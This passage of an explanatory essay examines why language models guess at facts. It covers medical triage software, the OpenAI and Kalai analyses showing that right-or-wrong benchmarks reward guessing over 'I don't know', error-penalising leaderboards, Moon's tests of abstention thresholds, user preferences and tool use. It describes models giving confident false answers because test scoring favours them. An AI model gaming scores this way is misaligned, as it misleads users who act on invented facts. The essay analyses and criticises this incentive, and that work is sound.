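The existing service can be slow. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. When GOV.UK Chat can't help, people may have to phone a helpline. GDS plans to let the chatbot transfer them to the right department's staff within the same conversation, but the chatbot couldn't yet do this in March 2026. Some government call centres take about 100,000 calls a day, according to *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, a press release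 from DSIT, the responsible ministry. It says the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions, which would leave staff more time for complicated cases.

Nash and colleagues warn that if software handles the normal films and radiologists see only the difficult ones, the radiologists may get more tired and make more mistakes. They may also lose their sense of what a normal film looks like, and trainees would have fewer chances to develop one. Sending radiologists a random selection of the films that the software called normal would help with this and show how often the software is wrong, but each extra film would reduce the time saved.

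### Writing, plans and code

ChestLink's output is easy to withhold because it is always the same statement, that the film shows no abnormality. A full radiology report describes what the image shows, and programs that write such reports can go wrong in more ways. In a comparison of four generative models described by RSNA, the share of acceptable reports ranged from 28% to 67% and the hallucination rate from 5% to 55%.

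The usefulness formula works only if every reply is right, wrong or an abstention. OpenAI applies these categories only to questions with a single right answer. A request for a wedding speech has no right answer, and the user doesn't want the program to abstain unless it is 90% sure of the wording. The speech may still get a fact wrong, such as the year the couple met, but withholding the whole speech would be a poor way to avoid that.

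Long factual documents pose a similar problem. If a report makes 50 independent claims and each is 98% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. For a 90% chance, each claim would have to be about 99.8% likely to be true. A system that applied a confidence threshold to the whole report would therefore withhold nearly every long document. Magesh and colleagues similarly note that Westlaw's long answers contain more statements that could be false.

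A program could instead delete its low-confidence claims. This works for a list of unrelated facts, but the parts of a plan depend on each other. If a travel plan omits a train connection because the departure time is uncertain, the traveller can't complete the journey from the plan alone. A visible gap is still better than an invented time, because the traveller knows what to look up. How much better depends on how easily they can find the missing information.

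Code is easier to check because a developer can run it. A system could withhold any program that fails its tests, much as Lean rejects an invalid proof. However, tests cover only the cases someone thought to include, and a program can pass them all and still be too badly written to use. FrontierCode, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, therefore grades a model's changes to real software projects by whether the projects' maintainers would accept them.

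Other tests of practical work also score models without counting right and wrong answers. GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, rates models through blind pairwise comparisons of their work. HealthBench grades replies in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians, and AutomationBench-AA measures the share of a task's objectives that a model completes without breaking set rules. These methods can show that one piece of work is better than another when both have faults, but they don't produce a selective risk or coverage figure, so they can't be used to calculate a break-even penalty.

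## Why abstaining systems have not replaced general-purpose models

Databases, answer engines and proof checkers avoid most false answers within their limits. None of them has replaced general-purpose language models, partly because a program restricted to questions with a single right answer can't write a speech or plan a trip. General-purpose models could still do those tasks if they abstained on the factual questions they can't answer, so this doesn't explain why they guess at facts so often. The proposed explanations for the guessing are how developers test models, what users like, and the cost of estimating confidence.

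### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". OpenAI's 2025 paper contains a short proof that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading:

1. The model may not know which answer is right, but it knows that at least one possible answer would earn the point.
2. There are finitely many possible answers, so their probabilities of being right add up to at least 1.
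3. At least one answer therefore has a probability above zero, and giving it has an expected score above zero.
4. Abstaining always scores exactly zero, which is worse.

A random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, but a random guess on a multiple-choice question with four options earns an average of a quarter of a point. A model that can reliably answer 60 of 100 such questions would score 60 if it abstained on the rest and about 70 if it guessed. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four of the best-known tests give no reward for abstaining. Two of them, MMLU and HellaSwag, are multiple-choice, so guessing raises the expected score even when the model picks at random. On GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, guessing helps as long as the model has some chance of being right.

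The first step of the proof fails if the correct answer is that nobody can tell. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a Christian and a Muslim run from an explosion, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that there isn't enough information, so a model that guesses is marked wrong.

Such questions are rare on the main leaderboards. In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests from four of them: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten, covering science, mathematics, reasoning, following instructions and repairing software, graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

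The tenth, WildBench, uses real conversations between users and chatbots, and a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply with false claims.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, grades answers only as right or wrong. At the time of the review, every reported score on it was below 30%. A model could have replaced all its wrong answers, more than 70% of the total, with "I don't know" and kept the same score. The exam also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly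 with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score.

Ten tests are a small sample, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. But Google and OpenAI published results on several of the ten when they released new models, so developers paid attention to these tests.

The tests can affect a model even if nobody trains it on their questions, because developers use the scores to choose between training data, designs and methods. Kalai and colleagues argue that this favors models that guess over more trustworthy ones. On SimpleQA, for example, a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini over GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made almost four times as many errors.

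This is evidence that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how much the incentive changes the models. A direct test would need two development teams that started with the same model and tried to improve different scores. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so accuracy on one test can't have been decisive. The argument explains why developers build models that guess, but not why people use them, since few users have checked how a chatbot scored on a graduate-level science test.

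### Leaderboards that penalise wrong answers

The survey describes the situation in 2025, and some prominent rankings have since begun to penalise errors. When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Within a year, the highest net score rose from about 5 to 54, even though the company had removed easy questions.

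Artificial Analysis already counted the test towards its Intelligence Index in September 2026. When it changed most of the other tests, it kept this one's weights at 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate.

For a program that abstains on everything, one more right answer per hundred questions would add 0.1 points to the index, and one more wrong answer would subtract 0.05. A guess therefore raises the expected score if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's scores, the threshold is higher, at about 58%. The hallucination rate divides a model's errors by a number of responses that shrinks as the model gets more questions right, so each error counts more.

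If SimpleQA replaced AA-Omniscience in the index, GPT-5-mini would get 5.4 of the 15 available points and o4-mini would get 2.2. The gap favours the model that abstains and is large enough to matter to a developer.

The formula can also lower a model's score for a right answer. Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 68 of every 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and gives neither a right nor a wrong answer to the other 10. If it answered one of those 10 correctly, its accuracy would rise, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 22 in 32 to 22 in 31, and its combined score would fall very slightly.

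The other tests in the index give little reason to abstain. Half of the index's weight comes from five tests that Artificial Analysis grades as pass or fail, including HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions. In another test, AA-Briefcase, models work through simulated business projects. They have a tool for abandoning impossible tasks, with instructions not to use it "to escape difficulty".

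AutomationBench-AA, which has a weight of 5%, does reward some caution, because a model that breaks one of a task's rules loses all its credit for the objectives it completed. A model that has completed 80% of a task should take a step that would complete the rest only if the risk of breaking a rule is below 20%. A model that does nothing also scores zero, so the penalty encourages models to stop before a step that is too risky, but not to decline the task.

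Error penalties now have some influence on a major ranking, and the leading models make far fewer errors than they did a year earlier. The timing fits the argument about incentives, but it doesn't prove the ranking caused the improvement. Customer complaints about false answers would also have given developers a reason to reduce errors.

### Stating the penalty in the question

OpenAI argues that a few separate tests of uncertainty are not enough as long as hundreds of others reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose adding a penalty to the existing tests and stating it in each question, which they call an open rubric. For example, the instructions could state a penalty of 3 and tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

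Some human exams have told candidates in advance that wrong answers are penalized, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. If a test for AI models stated its penalty, a single model could score best at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. Otherwise, a model that abstains often would score best when the penalty is high, and one that rarely abstains would score best when it is low.

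Such instructions can change a ranking. Telling both of OpenAI's small models to guess reversed their order on SimpleQA, because GPT-5-mini no longer lost points for abstaining without being instructed to.

The proposal only works if models follow the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether they do, using 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions offered partial credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to a penalty for errors. With 75% credit for an abstention, all 12 scored worse than a program that always abstained.

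Moon then added one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%, but the models still did not appear to respond to the penalty. When Moon raised the threshold from 50% to 90%, which should have increased abstention, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

When instructed never to abstain, the models answered between 35% and 61% of the questions correctly. When they abstained on 91% of questions, they must have withheld many answers that would have been correct.

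Some of their decisions also contradicted each other. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure should also decline it when it needs to be 90% sure. Without the added line, one version broke this rule on 40% of the questions.

The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their own confidence. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare two numbers, such as 70% and 90%. The models still did not apply the rule. Their average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means no response to the stated threshold and 1 means a sharp switch at it.

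The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded better to stated penalties, so Moon's results don't rule out open rubrics for the best models. But they mean that a tester should vary the penalty and check that the answers change with it.

A separate program can apply the threshold instead. With a calibrated P(True) filter, raising the threshold can never increase the number of answers. But when Moon calibrated the filter on TriviaQA and used it on a different set of questions, the filter did worse at a 75% threshold than the added line about abstaining.

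Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so even a model that obeyed every stated penalty might guess in everyday use. A company could include a threshold in the chatbot's standing instructions, but no single threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues compare inventing the meaning of an acronym with inventing the number of people a lift can safely carry, which is more dangerous. A model would have to judge for itself how much harm an error could do.

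### What users like

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different explanation in a 2023 conversation with Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, at its Dreamforce conference (ITPro, *OpenAI's Sam Altman*). In the edited version Salesforce published as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman says that much of these systems' value is closely related to their hallucinating. He argues that people who want to look something up already have databases, while a language model can come up with new ideas. A developer could make a model that never says anything it isn't completely sure about, he says, but "it won't have the magic that people like so much".

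Altman therefore accepted that such a model was possible and doubted only that people would want it. But he conflated inventing something on request with guessing at a fact, even though he said himself that people want a model to be creative at some times and factual at others. A model could decline to guess a train time for a tourist and still invent a town for a novelist, as long as it could tell the two requests apart.

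Altman also chose the most extreme confidence threshold, 100%. A model would have to withhold nearly every answer at that threshold, but at 90% it could still give most of its correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience suggest that a strong model can abstain on many hard questions and still answer most of them. Altman offered no data on what users did when a model abstained.

OpenAI has also changed its emphasis. Its 2025 post describes abstaining as part of humility, one of the company's core values, and its published rules for model behaviour rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

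A better argument that users will favour a model that guesses is that they notice every abstention but only some of the errors. Suppose one model abstains on 30 of 100 questions, while another guesses on those 30 and gets 6 right and 24 wrong. If users notice only a quarter of the wrong answers, they see 6 failures from the second model and 30 from the first. They will probably think the second is much better, even though it has given them 18 falsehoods they still believe. Training a model on their ratings would then teach it to guess.

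WildBench's grading instructions reflect a similar preference, since a fair answer with hallucinations can rank above one that doesn't help. But this preference should weaken when users discover errors. For example, a lawyer who is caught in court with a citation the system invented is likely to remember that longer than the times a system abstained.

There is little direct evidence of how users react to abstention. A useful experiment would give similar groups of people the same chatbot with different confidence thresholds for answering, and record who came back, who checked the answers, and who acted on false ones. Ratings collected right after each reply wouldn't be enough, because people may not yet know the reply was wrong.

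The history of voice assistants is only weak evidence that users dislike abstention. Older versions of Siri and Alexa left many factual questions unanswered, and their makers have turned to language models. But a language model can also follow a conversation, summarise a message and handle requests that nobody programmed in advance, so the change would have made sense even if users had not minded unanswered questions.

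Some users also seem to want a cautious model. One hoped that MiniCPM5-1B would be almost ideal for retrieving knowledge. But people who want a model that rarely errs probably also want it to answer most of their questions.

### The cost of estimating confidence

A developer may also leave out a confidence check because it costs money. The agreement check on SimpleQA, for example, at least doubled the work for each question. The experiment cost roughly three cents per question for each model and set of instructions, including grading. An extra cent or two per question would hardly matter to a law firm, but a company that offers a free chatbot would notice if its computing costs doubled.

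Some methods, such as P(True) and probes, take less compute, though, and a model trained to abstain needs no extra step. The added compute is therefore a good reason not to answer every question twice, but it does not adequately explain why a model never abstains.

The larger drawback is probably that a cautious system withholds right answers and needs its threshold fitted, then refitted as the model and its users' questions change.

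### Calculators, search engines and proof checkers inside the models

General-purpose models have also taken over some of the work of systems that can't guess. A chatbot can send a sum to a calculator, look up a fact on the web or pass a proof to Lean, then write a reply based on the result. For many users, this removes the reason to choose a separate program. Whether the reply is as reliable as the separate program depends on how much of the process the language model still controls.

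A simple example is counting letters. In May 2025, OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to answer only if it knew. In ten attempts it said 2 or 3, but the right answer is 1. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. The models had trouble because they receive words in pieces, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as single letters.

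DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and answered correctly. A one-line program would count the letters correctly every time, but a model with access to one still has to detect when to use it, and DeepSeek-V3's answer gave no indication that it might be wrong.

Once the model decides to use a tool, it has to send the right input and report the result correctly. Suppose it uses a calculator for 95% of sums and works out the rest itself, getting 10% of those wrong. When it uses the calculator, it enters the wrong sum 1% of the time and miscopies 0.1% of the results. About 1.5% of its answers will then be wrong, even though the calculator makes no mistakes. About a third of those errors will come from the sums the model worked out itself.

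The developer can prevent some of these errors with ordinary software. A program could detect every sum, send it to the calculator and paste the result into the reply, so that the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic or copy the answer. It could also withhold any reply that contains a figure the calculator didn't produce.

Neither measure would catch a calculation that doesn't fit the question. Suppose someone asks how much tax a £120 price includes at a rate of 20%. The model might use the calculator to find 20% of £120 and report £24. The arithmetic is correct, but the tax is £20, because the price without tax is £100. A standalone calculator has the same limitation, but its user chooses the calculation and can see it. If a chatbot shows only the result, its user can't see that it ran the wrong calculation.

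Search gives weaker protection because the pages it finds may be false, out of date or about something else. OpenAI's 2025 paper adds that search doesn't change the incentive to guess. If the search finds nothing and a test gives no credit for abstaining, the model still scores best by making something up. This problem extends beyond tests. The legal research tools searched real cases and still produced false statements about them.

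A model that misreads an abbreviation such as MCP may also find accurate pages about the wrong subject and summarise them with confidence.

Proof checkers keep more of their reliability, because Lean's result doesn't depend on the model's description of it. A mathematician can rerun the proof without the model and read the formal statement to see what Lean has verified. But the guarantee covers only that statement, and a reader may wrongly conclude that Lean has also checked a written argument, as could easily have happened with GPT-6 Astra's corrected factorisation.

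The other tools' guarantees likewise hold if an outside program enforces them, or if the user can see the input and output and check that they fit the question. The guarantees are lost if the model decides when to use the tool and the user sees only fluent text.

Many people will accept occasional errors from a system that can do more. Someone who wants to split a restaurant bill gains little from a separate calculator if a chatbot gets 98.5% of sums right and can also suggest the restaurant. An engineer who needs a thousand correct calculations would still be better off with the calculator, because the chatbot would get about 15 of them wrong at that rate.
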